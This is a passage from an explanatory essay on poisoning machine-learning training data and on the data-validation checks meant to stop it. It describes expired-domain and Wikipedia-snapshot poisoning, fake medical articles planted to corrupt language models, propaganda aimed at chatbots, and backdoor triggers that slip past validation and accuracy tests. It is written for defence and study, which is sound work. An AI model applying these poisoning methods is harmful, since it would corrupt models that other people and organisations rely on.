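| The dataset is public | C falls and p rises, because the attacker can practise on a copy; V rises if many models use it | Outsiders can find the poison, which raises q |
| The model retrains automatically on new data | p rises, because the attacker gets repeated attempts | Later clean data may weaken the poison |

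Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If a model retrains every month and each monthly attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 72%. The attacker's costs and risk of getting caught also add up over the twelve attempts.

Only two of these five weaknesses, thin coverage and unknown origin, would count as faults in an ordinary audit of data quality. The other three concern who can add to the data, who can see the data, and how soon new data reach the model. Wrong labels can raise p by bringing the classes closer together, but they don't make a false record easier to get into the table or harder to trace afterwards.

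### Buying expired domains

One ordinary data fault makes an attack easier. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers of these datasets distribute lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, instead of the images. Users download the pictures themselves, and the picture at an address may have changed since the publisher made the list. The paper calls an attack that exploits such a change split-view poisoning.

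The attacker exploits expired domains. When a domain name's registration lapses, anyone can take over the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, so they look for lapsed domains whose captions already suit their purpose.

The share of pictures on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, a 2022 list of more than two billion pictures, to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces. Older lists generally had more dead links and were cheaper to take over. But an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M for under $1,000 when it came out in August 2022, because domains had expired while the list was being built, which took nearly a year.

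For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. To test what an attacker could do with that control, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

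An attacker who buys an expired domain that hosted some of a dataset's pictures can reach only people who download them after the purchase. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, put no pictures on them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

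Wikipedia editors usually remove vandalism within a few minutes. However, developers train models on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at intervals, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on a page when the copying program reached it. An attacker who knows when the program will reach a page can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

It is easy to predict when a given article will be copied. At the time of the study, Wikimedia started copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each snapshot took nearly a day. Several programs each copied a block of articles in order and at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published their progress live. A program that copied an article seven hours into one snapshot would reach it about seven hours into the next. Most of the study's predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

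The attacker has to make a malicious edit before the snapshot is taken, but late enough that editors are unlikely to remove it first. About 32% of removals took longer than an hour. An estimated 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot if the attacker chose the best moment to edit each article.

The 6.5% was calculated from past edits, since the group thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. The paper treats it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but adds that bans and edit limits would probably keep a real attacker well below it. On the other hand, the estimate allows only one attempt per article. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the rate for the most exposed was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

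### Fixes since 2023

The remedy for expired domains is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture so that users can discard any picture that has changed. According to the paper's revised version, six of the datasets now come with hashes. The group also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads the group observed. Three datasets released after the paper first came out, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes.

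Checking hashes also removes a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, but a website can cause a mismatch just by resizing or recompressing a picture. A developer who keeps only the pictures that match therefore gets a much less complete dataset.

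For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. On the English edition, giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. In May 2025, guidance from the NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as taken at known times and told developers to treat both attacks as viable threats. But the guidance repeated the prices from the earlier research, so it is not a new measurement of how exposed the datasets are.

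Text and pictures gathered straight from the web are harder to protect because no trusted original exists to compare them with. One option in the guidance is to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would raise C, since the attacker would have to control many sites instead of one.

### What the attacker knows about the data

Publishing a dataset also reveals its records to attackers. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) examines how much this knowledge helps them. It compares a data-aware attacker, who sees the training records before writing the poison, with a data-oblivious attacker, who does not. Both know the learning method and the population that the records come from.

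The task was feature selection, in which a program selects the facts about each case that help predict the outcome. The program used LASSO, which fits a linear model and sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. An attacker succeeded by changing which features the program kept. Deng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the data-aware attacker is strictly stronger.

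Suppose, for example, that a bank stores 1,000 irrelevant facts about each borrower, and its program keeps any fact whose correlation with repayment exceeds a cut-off. In any one table of borrowers, a few of these facts, say ten, will come close to the cut-off by luck. Suppose also that an attacker can add only enough false records to push one of those ten over it. An attacker who can see the table picks one of the ten and succeeds, but one who knows only the statistics of the whole population can't tell which facts came close, so a guess has a 1% chance of succeeding.

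Keeping the records secret can therefore lower p, and Deng and colleagues argue that this gives companies a security reason to protect privacy. In some of their experiments, even an attacker who knew a fifth of the records did little better than one who knew none. They distinguish keeping the records secret from hiding how a system works, a practice security engineers distrust. Their reason is that the attacker may know everything except which records were randomly sampled. A cryptographic key also depends on keeping a random choice secret.

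Secrecy protects against some attacks better than others. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe how an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, and design poison against it to use on the real one. They also note that a simple backdoor requires almost no knowledge of the target. The attacker invents the backdoor's trigger, so the attack doesn't rely on a borderline case already in the data. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from looking for errors and poison.

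### Cheap medical misinformation

A language model that answers medical questions is easier to attack through its training data when more of its medical text comes from places where anybody can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes both material from the open web and papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. An attacker can put hundreds of fake studies on a website in an afternoon, but would struggle to get them into medical journals.

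Researchers found that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to repeat medical errors. In one version, which Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 fake articles about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. They used an AI system to write the fake articles and produced 150,000, on various subjects, within 24 hours.

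NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, adds that an attacker could hide the false text in a page's code, where web crawlers would collect it but visitors wouldn't see it. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so the attacker would run little risk of discovery before release if the developer relied on those tests.

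One proposed defence checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in its developers' tests. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so nearly a fifth of the warnings were false alarms.

The simulation is good evidence that C can be very low, but weaker evidence that anyone would find the attack worthwhile, because the team measured harm in the models' answers and not the benefit to whoever might plant the articles. Someone who wants to spread doubts about vaccines can also post the same articles on social media and reach readers that day. Poisoning a model is the better choice only if many people ask it about vaccines and believe the answers.

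### Data voids and the Pravda network

A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes creating a web page that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, with himself in first place. Everything on the page was false, but less than a day later leading chatbots were repeating it, presumably because nobody else had written about the subject.

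The example shows why a void raises p and often lowers V. One page was enough because no other pages competed with it, and there were no others because hardly anyone cares which journalist eats the most hot dogs. A void is worth more to an attacker when the few people who ask have a lot at stake, as with a rare disease, or when many people are about to ask, as in the first hours after a disaster.

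The best-known suspected attempt to exploit chatbots in this way is the Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper of the same name. Its roughly 150 websites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a practice it called "LLM grooming". The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Many outlets covered the result, including Axios in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots,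 study finds* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different figures. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 cited the site while reporting that the claim was disputed or unverified, and only four cited it as support. In an informal retest published on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot also rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested.

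Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing the full set, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to debunk it. Three of the 13 questions they asked were about well-known false claims that the press had already debunked. Almost all of the Pravda citations came in answers to the other ten, which were NewsGuard's questions and others that closely matched details found only in Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations result from data voids, not successful grooming.

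The study was small and took place on a single day. That was about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so the companies may have blocked some of the sites by then. Alyukov and colleagues expected grooming to produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, and voids to produce them only on obscure ones. But they accept that people may create some voids artificially, and an attacker who fills voids on purpose would also produce the second pattern. The results are good evidence that the network has had little effect on ordinary questions, but they don't establish what its operators want.

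The evidence for deliberate targeting is mostly circumstantial, resting on the network's huge output and its apparent lack of interest in human readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project's researchers refer to a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda, which is more cautious than the headline. Even if the operators have that intent, 3.6 million copied articles look more like an attempt to cover everything than a search for thinly covered topics.

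### Live search is not training

Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can use pages that aren't in their training data. The hot dog page reached them in less than a day, which points to live search, since developers don't collect new text and train a new model that quickly. Schneier's title, however, attributes the result to training data. Reports on the Pravda network also mix the two. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, while NewsGuard, quoted in Meduza (2025), refers to infiltrating their "retrieved data". A link to a Pravda page in an answer is evidence that the chatbot found the page in a search, but not that its developer trained on it.

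An attacker who targets live search can see within a day whether the attack worked and revise the page if it didn't, so each attempt takes little effort. The effect lasts only while the page stays online and the search engine keeps showing it, and the company can end it by blocking the site. Poison in training data may take months to reach a model, and the attacker may never learn whether it did. But if the poison works, its effect stays in the model until the developer retrains it, even if the page is taken down. The published tests of the Pravda network mostly measure attacks on live search.

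### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data because they object to AI. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that supplies links to code containing deliberate logic errors. Website owners can hide the links in their pages, where a company's web crawler may follow them and collect the code as training data. On the project's website, its members say they want to damage machine intelligence, which they describe as a threat to the human species. One member told The Register, a technology news site, that those involved work for major US AI companies.

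Artists, by contrast, object to companies training on their work without permission. They use tools such as Nightshade, which makes a picture harder for an AI system to learn from without visibly changing it. These artists may be satisfied if companies leave their pictures out of the training data, even if the tool never damages a model.

For a protester, V doesn't depend much on weaknesses in the data. Poison Fountain targets the AI industry as a whole, and the protests described in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* target the best-known products, whose owners probably filter their data more than most. Protesters may also act when p is tiny, because they value publicity and a sense of having resisted whatever the outcome. Open contribution makes this protest possible, since web crawlers collect pages from people who have no other access to the companies'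 data.

The expected penalty for poisoning data is uncertain. An article reposted on SoylentNews, *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, notes that computer misuse laws in the US and the UK may apply, but the legal position of individual users is unclear. An artist who alters their own pictures on their own website seems to take less risk than somebody who plants faulty code to damage other people's systems.

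### Do attackers choose targets by data quality?

There is little direct evidence that poor data makes a system a more attractive target. A fair test would compare how often people attack systems of similar value whose data differ in quality, and none of these studies did that. TechRadar asserts that hospitals, banks and government agencies are "more attractive targets" because their models often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks, but it offers no evidence. The claim is a reasonable but limited inference, since if two systems are worth the same to an attacker, the one that is easier and safer to attack should appeal more.

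The known cases don't show whether attackers choose systems for their poor data or for the attention an attack would bring. Cinà and colleagues list Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users, and Google's image search, where extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers". Both systems accepted material from strangers, and the second attack used a phrase that presumably had few genuine pictures to compete with. But both belonged to famous companies, and an attack on an obscure system with the same weaknesses would have brought much less attention. Cinà and colleagues also cite research in which companies named poisoning as the threat they feared most, but this is evidence of what worries defenders, not of how attackers choose targets.

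Carlini and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They noted that their domain attack had been possible for years and looked for signs that someone had used it. In the 2018 dataset, they found one domain that had changed owner and now served different pictures, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. The search covered only this method and could have missed a careful attacker. Still, if weak data and a low price were enough to attract attackers, we would expect someone to have tried a $60 attack. Most likely, few people had anything to gain from corrupting an image model.

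There is also a good argument that better data attract more attackers. Suppose the gang from the first example considers a large bank with well-kept records and tight security, where it has a 3% chance of gaining $1 million. The attempt costs $10,000, and a 10% risk of the same $50,000 penalty adds an expected $5,000. The gang would earn $15,000 on average, more than three times what it would earn from attacking the small bank with poor data.

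Good data can make a successful attack more rewarding. Developers train on Wikipedia because it is comprehensive and fairly reliable, and it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. One false sentence there can reach many more models than the same sentence on a neglected website. A hospital that trusts its model will act on more of its answers with less checking. Complete and correct records are also worth more than incomplete or inaccurate ones to someone who wants to extract personal information.

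Poor data can also reduce what an attacker gains. A fraudster who poisons the training data to get one false loan approved may still be refused if the model makes many random mistakes. If the model often approves bad loans by accident, the fraudster may get the loan without poisoning anything.

Cleaning a dataset can both lower p and raise V. If the bank halves the gang's chance of success, but its better model lets it offer loans three times as large, the expected gain from an attack rises by 50%. Unless the attack also became more expensive or riskier, the bank would be a more attractive target despite being harder to attack.

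## What does data validation check, and what does each check stop?

Data validation means checking data against stated expectations before using it. A check may compare a record with a written rule, the rest of its batch, an earlier batch, or a hash recorded earlier. Each check finds only the faults that show up in its comparison, so a team can run many checks and still train a model on a false record.

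### A batch of loan records

Suppose the bank with the eight past loans receives 1,000 new records, including these seven. The borrowers in records F and G repaid, so the outcomes recorded for both are wrong.

| Record | Age | Annual income | Existing debt | Stated debt share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | forty thousand | $8,000 | 20% | repaid |
| B | 290 | $45,000 | $9,000 | 20% | repaid |
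| C | 33 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 52% | repaid |
| D | 47 | | $21,000 | | defaulted |
| E | 58 | $70,000 | $14,000 | 20% | repaid |
| F | 44 | $52,000 | $7,800 | 15% | defaulted |
| G | 39 | $50,000 | $18,000 | 36% | defaulted |

The first check compares the batch with a schema, which specifies the columns the table must have, the type of value in each, and any fixed list of permitted words. Record A fails because its income is text where the schema requires a number. The check would also catch the misspelling "defualted" or a batch with no outcome column.

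Record B fails a range rule that requires ages to be between 18 and 110. Range rules also limit how much one false record can change a model, but any value within the range passes. If a clerk types 92 for a borrower aged 29, the rule won't catch the error.

Each value in record C is plausible on its own, but the record gives debt as 52% of income, when $10,000 is 25% of $40,000. A cross-field rule recomputes the share and finds the contradiction. The rule doesn't identify which of the three figures is wrong, so somebody has to look at the original application.

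A rule can also compare one table with another. Checking each outcome against the bank's payments ledger will catch both F and G if the ledger is right. A rule that uses only the batch couldn't prove either outcome false, because "defaulted" is a permitted value and people with such debts do sometimes default.

Record D has no income. A single limit on blanks for the whole batch can miss the harm they do. If 30 of the 1,000 incomes are blank, the column is still 97% complete. But if 24 of those blanks belong to the batch's 100 defaulters, dropping the incomplete rows removes 24% of the defaults and less than 1% of the repaid loans. The bank should count blanks separately for each outcome before it decides what to do with them.

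Record E is identical to record 7 in the original table. It may be a copy, or a different borrower may have the same figures, and only a unique loan number can show which. Copies with small differences are harder to find. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners recommends fuzzy matching and clustering, which can detect similar records. These methods help with copies made by clerical error, but an attacker who adds many false records can make those records differ from each other as much as genuine ones do.

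The next check compares the batch's distributions with those of the last batch the bank accepted. If a branch starts sending monthly instead of annual incomes, each figure of $4,000 may be within the permitted range, but a fall in the median from $48,000 to $4,000 is obvious. A recession that doubles the number of defaults will also set off an alarm, although the data are correct. One record in 1,000 can change a category's share by only 0.1 percentage points, so F and G pass.

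Finally, a label audit trains a model on some of the records and looks for labels in the other records to which the model assigns a low probability. It will probably flag F, because borrowers with debts at 15% of income rarely default, and pass G, because a default at 36% is not surprising.

If the bank adds F, the error the audit found, to its eight loans and retrains, the threshold stays at 40%, which still makes the fewest mistakes. If it instead adds G, the error the audit missed, the threshold falls to 35.5% and the applicant at 38% loses the loan.

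### TensorFlow Data Validation

Google's engineers built a system that runs such checks on every batch entering a machine-learning pipeline. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that input errors can cancel out any gains from faster or more accurate training. They recommend treating data as a production asset and giving it as much care as the algorithm.

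Google released the tool as TensorFlow Data Validation. It computes summary statistics for each column and uses them to draft a schema, which an engineer then corrects. The tool compares each new batch with the schema and reports any anomalies. A June 2026 copy of TensorFlow's project page still lists missing features, out-of-range values and wrong types as examples of what the tool detects.

For a column of categories, the tool can measure change by the largest difference in any one category's share:

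distance = max |new share − old share|.

Suppose car loans rose from 40% of the last batch to 43% of this one, while home loans fell from 35% to 34% and business loans from 25% to 23%. The distance is 3 percentage points, so the batch passes if the alarm is set at 5 points. An engineer can explain this rule to a loan officer in one sentence, which makes the alarm level easier to choose.

An attacker could still change 400 outcomes in a batch of 10,000 loans and stay below the rule's 5-point limit, if the batch otherwise matched the previous one. The attacker could also keep the totals of repaid and defaulted loans the same by marking 50 florists who repaid as defaulters and 50 salaried defaulters as having repaid. A comparison of single columns would then find no difference.

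The tool can use the same distance to compare the training data with the inputs the model receives in use. For numbers, it compares the spread of values instead. This would have caught the earlier mismatch between monthly incomes from a web form and annual incomes in the training table.

### Deequ

Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe a system from Amazon's researchers for what they call "unit tests" for data, after the small automatic tests that programmers run on their code. The user states what should be true of a table, and the program works out which measurements it needs and takes them. Three of its measures are

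- completeness = rows with a value ÷ all rows
- compliance = rows that satisfy a given rule ÷ all rows
- uniqueness = values that appear exactly once ÷ all distinct values

In the bank's batch, the income column has a completeness of 970/1,000, or 97%. If 980 loan numbers appear once and 10 appear twice, uniqueness is 980/990, or about 99%. A test that requires every loan number to be unique fails, and the program reports the uniqueness figure with the failure.

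The program calculates each measure for the new records and for the whole table. It keeps running counts, so it doesn't have to reread the old records. Both figures are useful because a large table can hide a bad batch. If 400 of 1,000 new incomes are blank, the completeness of a table with a million earlier rows falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

Deequ can also compare a measure with its past values. In an example about a video service, Schelter and colleagues set a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error if it is more than four away. If batches average 1,000 loans with a standard deviation of 40, a batch triggers the warning when it has fewer than 880 loans or more than 1,120. An attacker could add 100 false records to an average-sized batch without triggering the warning. That is one false record for every ten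 genuine ones, more than three times the ratio that Suya and colleagues used to poison linear models.

Another test trains a small model to predict one column from others. In the video example, the test requires the model to predict a customer's country from postcode and city with 99% precision. This works where one fact nearly determines another. It is less useful for loan outcomes, which no model predicts that well even when the records are perfect.

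Deequ suggests some of these rules from a sample of the data. If a column has no blanks in the sample, it proposes a rule against blanks. If all the numbers fall within some range, it can propose that range. Schelter and colleagues expect a person to review the suggestions, because they may not hold for future data. Review also matters for security. If the sample already contains a false income of $10 million, the suggested range will admit other false incomes up to that amount. A schema that TensorFlow Data Validation drafts from poisoned data has the same weakness.

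Deequ, according to its project page, is an open-source library with the same purpose that runs on the data-processing system Apache Spark. With either tool, engineers still have to decide which alarms matter. When there are hundreds of columns and several rules for each, false alarms can hide the real ones, and engineers learn to ignore the alarms. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, report a method whose precision, the share of alarms that were justified, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If one alarm in five was real with the earlier method, about two in five would be with the new one. The result comes from a case study at one large technology company, so it may not apply to a bank.

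### Confident learning

A label audit needs a rule for deciding when a model disagrees with a label strongly enough to suggest an error. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) proposed the rule that Northcutt later used to look for errors in ten popular test sets. They released it as a free program, cleanlab, which works with any model that gives a probability for each label.

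The program first divides the data into parts, four in the paper's experiments. It trains on three parts and predicts the fourth, then repeats this until it has a prediction for every record from a model that did not train on that record. For each label j, it computes a threshold:

t_j = the average probability that the model gives to j, over all records with the label j.

A record with some other label counts as a probable j if the model gives j a probability of at least t_j. If several labels reach their thresholds, the program picks the most probable one.

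Suppose most of the bank's borrowers repay, so the model is readier to predict "repaid". On average, it gives 85% to "repaid" for records with that label, but only 40% to "defaulted" for recorded defaulters. Three records show how the rule works:

| Recorded outcome | Model's probability of "repaid" | Model's probability of "defaulted" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| repaid | 90% | 10% | label accepted |
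| repaid | 55% | 45% | probable default |
| defaulted | 70% | 30% | neither threshold reached, so not flagged |

A simpler program that used the model's most probable label would reverse the last two results, accepting the second label and flagging the third as an error. The separate thresholds correct for a model that is overconfident about one label or was trained on few examples of another.

The program also uses the counts to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose that of 1,000 records marked "repaid", 800 reach the threshold for "repaid", 50 count as probable defaults and 150 reach neither threshold. The program estimates that 50/850 of the 1,000 records, or about 59, have the wrong label.

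Northcutt and colleagues proved that the rule flags every wrong label and no correct ones under certain conditions on the errors and on the model's probabilities. In tests on CIFAR-10 with labels they had changed at random, removing the suspected errors before training gave better results than seven competing methods. On ImageNet, removal improved accuracy moderately. The program also estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so those labels reflect overlapping categories more than careless work.

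Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. The clerk who marks late payments as defaults breaks that assumption if some kinds of borrower pay late more often than others. In the earlier example, borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying appeared in the table as repaying only 49% of the time, so a model trained on the table gives them a 51% chance of default. With the thresholds above, confident learning accepts the clerk's false defaults because 49% is below the 85% needed for "repaid". It flags the group's correct "repaid" labels because 51% is above the 40% needed for "default". If the bank deletes the flagged records, all the group's remaining records will be labelled as defaults.

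Deletion is also riskier for loans than for photographs, because whether a borrower repays is partly chance. The correct label for a picture of a dog is usually "dog" whatever the model predicts, but a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying will sometimes default, and the bank needs that record to estimate the risk. Somebody should therefore check a flagged loan against the payments ledger, and correct or remove the record only if it doesn't match the ledger.

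### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Besides the contents of the records, validation checks who supplied them and whether anyone has altered them since. Comparing a file's hash with a stored one shows whether the file has changed, but an intruder who can alter the file may also be able to replace the stored hash.

A digital signature prevents that substitution. The bank uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made from that hash with the bank's secret key. An intruder can still change the file and compute a new hash, but can't sign that hash without the secret key.

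A Merkle tree extends this to individual records. The program hashes each of the eight loans separately to get eight short codes. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving four codes, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root. The bank signs only the root. If anyone changes record 8 from "repaid" to "defaulted", its code changes, and so does every code computed from it, including the root.

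The bank can show that record 8 belongs to the signed table using only the record and three codes: the one for record 7, the one for records 5 and 6 together, and the one for records 1 to 4 together. Anyone can combine these and compare the result with the signed root. For a table of a million records, 20 codes are enough. An auditor can therefore check one borrower's record without seeing anybody else's.

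Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built such a tree for a collection of sound recordings. Each record's code covers its identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data, and stops if the root doesn't match. Dahme also uses a type of signature that should withstand quantum computers. With the older type, somebody might keep copies of today's signed lists and forge replacements once a quantum computer can break the signatures. The joint guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures.

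### One false label, before and after signing

Whether these controls stop a false label depends on when it enters the data. In each row below, someone changes record 8's outcome from "repaid" to "defaulted", which would lower the bank's threshold from 40% to 32.5%.

| Where the change happens | Does the signature check pass? | Threshold learned | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the payments ledger, before the bank copies it | yes | 32.5% | the borrower's own bank statements |
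| In the copied table, before signing | yes | 32.5% | a comparison with the ledger |
| In the signed file | no | none, because training stops | the signature check |
| In a new version, signed by an employee with a valid key | yes | 32.5% | the log of changes, if someone reads it |
| In the computer's memory, after the check | yes | 32.5% | controls on the computer itself |

The signature stops one of the five changes. In the first two cases, it protects the false label as well as the true ones. Signing earlier protects more of the record's history. If the branch signs each outcome when the clerk enters it, an intruder has to corrupt the clerk's entry or steal the key. Dahme recommends that every stage, from recording to training, sign its output before the next stage uses it.

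Under the guidance, organisations that acquire data should sign them on arrival. The signature protects the data from then on, but if they came from somebody else, it doesn't cover anything that happened to them earlier. For the last row of the table, the guidance recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that other programs can't alter.

### Append-only logs and provenance records

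An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator could still alter an entry and rebuild the whole log, so Dahme suggests publishing the root hash somewhere outside the organisation's control.

The NSA guidance recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of every change, with each revision signed by whoever made it. If somebody permanently resizes or crops a picture, the new version becomes a separate entry. The program should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database. The guidance also recognises that an organisation may sometimes need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with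 a log that nobody can edit.

Provenance records show where each item came from. They are most useful after someone finds a problem. If the bank learns that one branch's computer was open to intruders in March, it can pull out the 300 records that came through that computer and check them against paper files. Without provenance, it would have to recheck all 10,000 records or keep using a model it no longer trusts. But provenance can't establish that a source was honest, and a trusted branch can supply false records whose origin is correctly documented.

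### Poison that passes a test of overall accuracy

False labels that pass all of a bank's checks may not change the finished model's overall test score, and Dahme's experiment shows why. The task was to identify vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne by sound, using about 9,600 recordings, of which trucks made up 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars and trained a small neural network. On average over three runs, the network misclassified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

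In any model, an attack that harms only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test data. Even a complete failure on trucks would lower it by at most about 2.7 points, which is easy to mistake for normal variation between runs. A separate score for each class would reveal the failure, as Dahme points out, but only for the classes that somebody thought to measure. For example, separate scores for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted would not reveal an attack on florists.

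The 95.7% figure is less certain. If the clean model had recognised most of the trucks, misclassifying them should have lowered the poisoned model's overall accuracy by a couple of points, but accuracy didn't fall at all. Dahme also reports flipping 192 truck labels in the strongest version of the attack, although the training set had only about 182 trucks. The paper is a single-author preprint that tested one small model on few trucks.

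### What each check catches

The table below sets the checks against the faults and attacks described so far. "Catches" means the check reliably finds the problem, "limits" means it finds some cases or reduces the harm, and "misses" means it does neither. These ratings are judgements based on how the checks work, not on one experiment.

| Fault or attack | Rules on fields and records | Comparison with last batch | Label audit | Hash and signature | Provenance and log |
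|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or misspelt category | catches | limits | misses | misses | misses |
| Whole batch in the wrong unit | limits | catches | misses | misses | limits |
| Blank fields and exact copies | catches | limits | misses | misses | misses |
| Random wrong labels | misses | misses | limits | misses | misses |
| One clerk's wrong idea of a default | misses | limits | misses | misses | limits |
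| False records with extreme values | limits | limits | limits | misses | limits |
| Plausible false records about one group | misses | misses | limits | misses | limits |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | limits | misses | limits | misses | limits |
| Change to a file after signing | misses | misses | misses | catches | limits |
| Real loan that the borrower defaults on deliberately | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses |

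Most of the entries marked "catches" are for accidents. The only attack that a check reliably catches is a change to a signed file. For the other attacks, validation forces the attacker to keep values within the range, vary their records, and work through a source that somebody can later trace.

Whether these checks stop a backdoor depends on its trigger. If the loan-purpose field accepts only six listed purposes, a nonsense word can't get in. But if the trigger is an income ending in 77, it will pass every rule. A label audit may flag two or three such records, because they show heavily indebted borrowers repaying, which rarely happens. But once there are enough records for a model to learn the trigger, the audit's own model can learn it too and predict the false labels, so the audit no longer flags them.

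Data validation cannot remedy the problem in the bottom row, because the record is true. The table leaves out comparison with an independent source, such as the payments ledger. This comparison could find the random errors, the clerk's mistakes and many of the false records. It is the strongest check on accuracy, but also the most expensive where no second source already exists.

### The joint guidance of 2025

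Guidance from the NSA and its partners covers both quality checks and security controls. It recommends looking for anomalies, removing duplicates and validating metadata (descriptions of where the data came from and how to read it), and repeating these checks before every training run. It also recommends hashes, signatures, access controls and provenance records. The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

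The guidance describes filtering web-scale data as a "best-effort endeavor" and states that prescribing exact methods is impractical. It calls for suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. Because this covers only known problems, a supplier could honestly certify a dataset that contains a lot of undiscovered poisoned data.

Two pieces of the guidance's advice look weak. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. The guidance recommends this only when there are few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues used just 250 poisoned documents, and the attack still worked when there was more clean text.

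The guidance also suggests using speed to distinguish an attack from drift, the ordinary change in a system's inputs over time. Slow changes suggest drift, and abrupt ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. But the guidance's first example of drift, a column that switches from miles to kilometres, is an abrupt change. An attacker can also work slowly, adding a few records a month. The speed of a change is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of the cause.

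### NIST and ENISA

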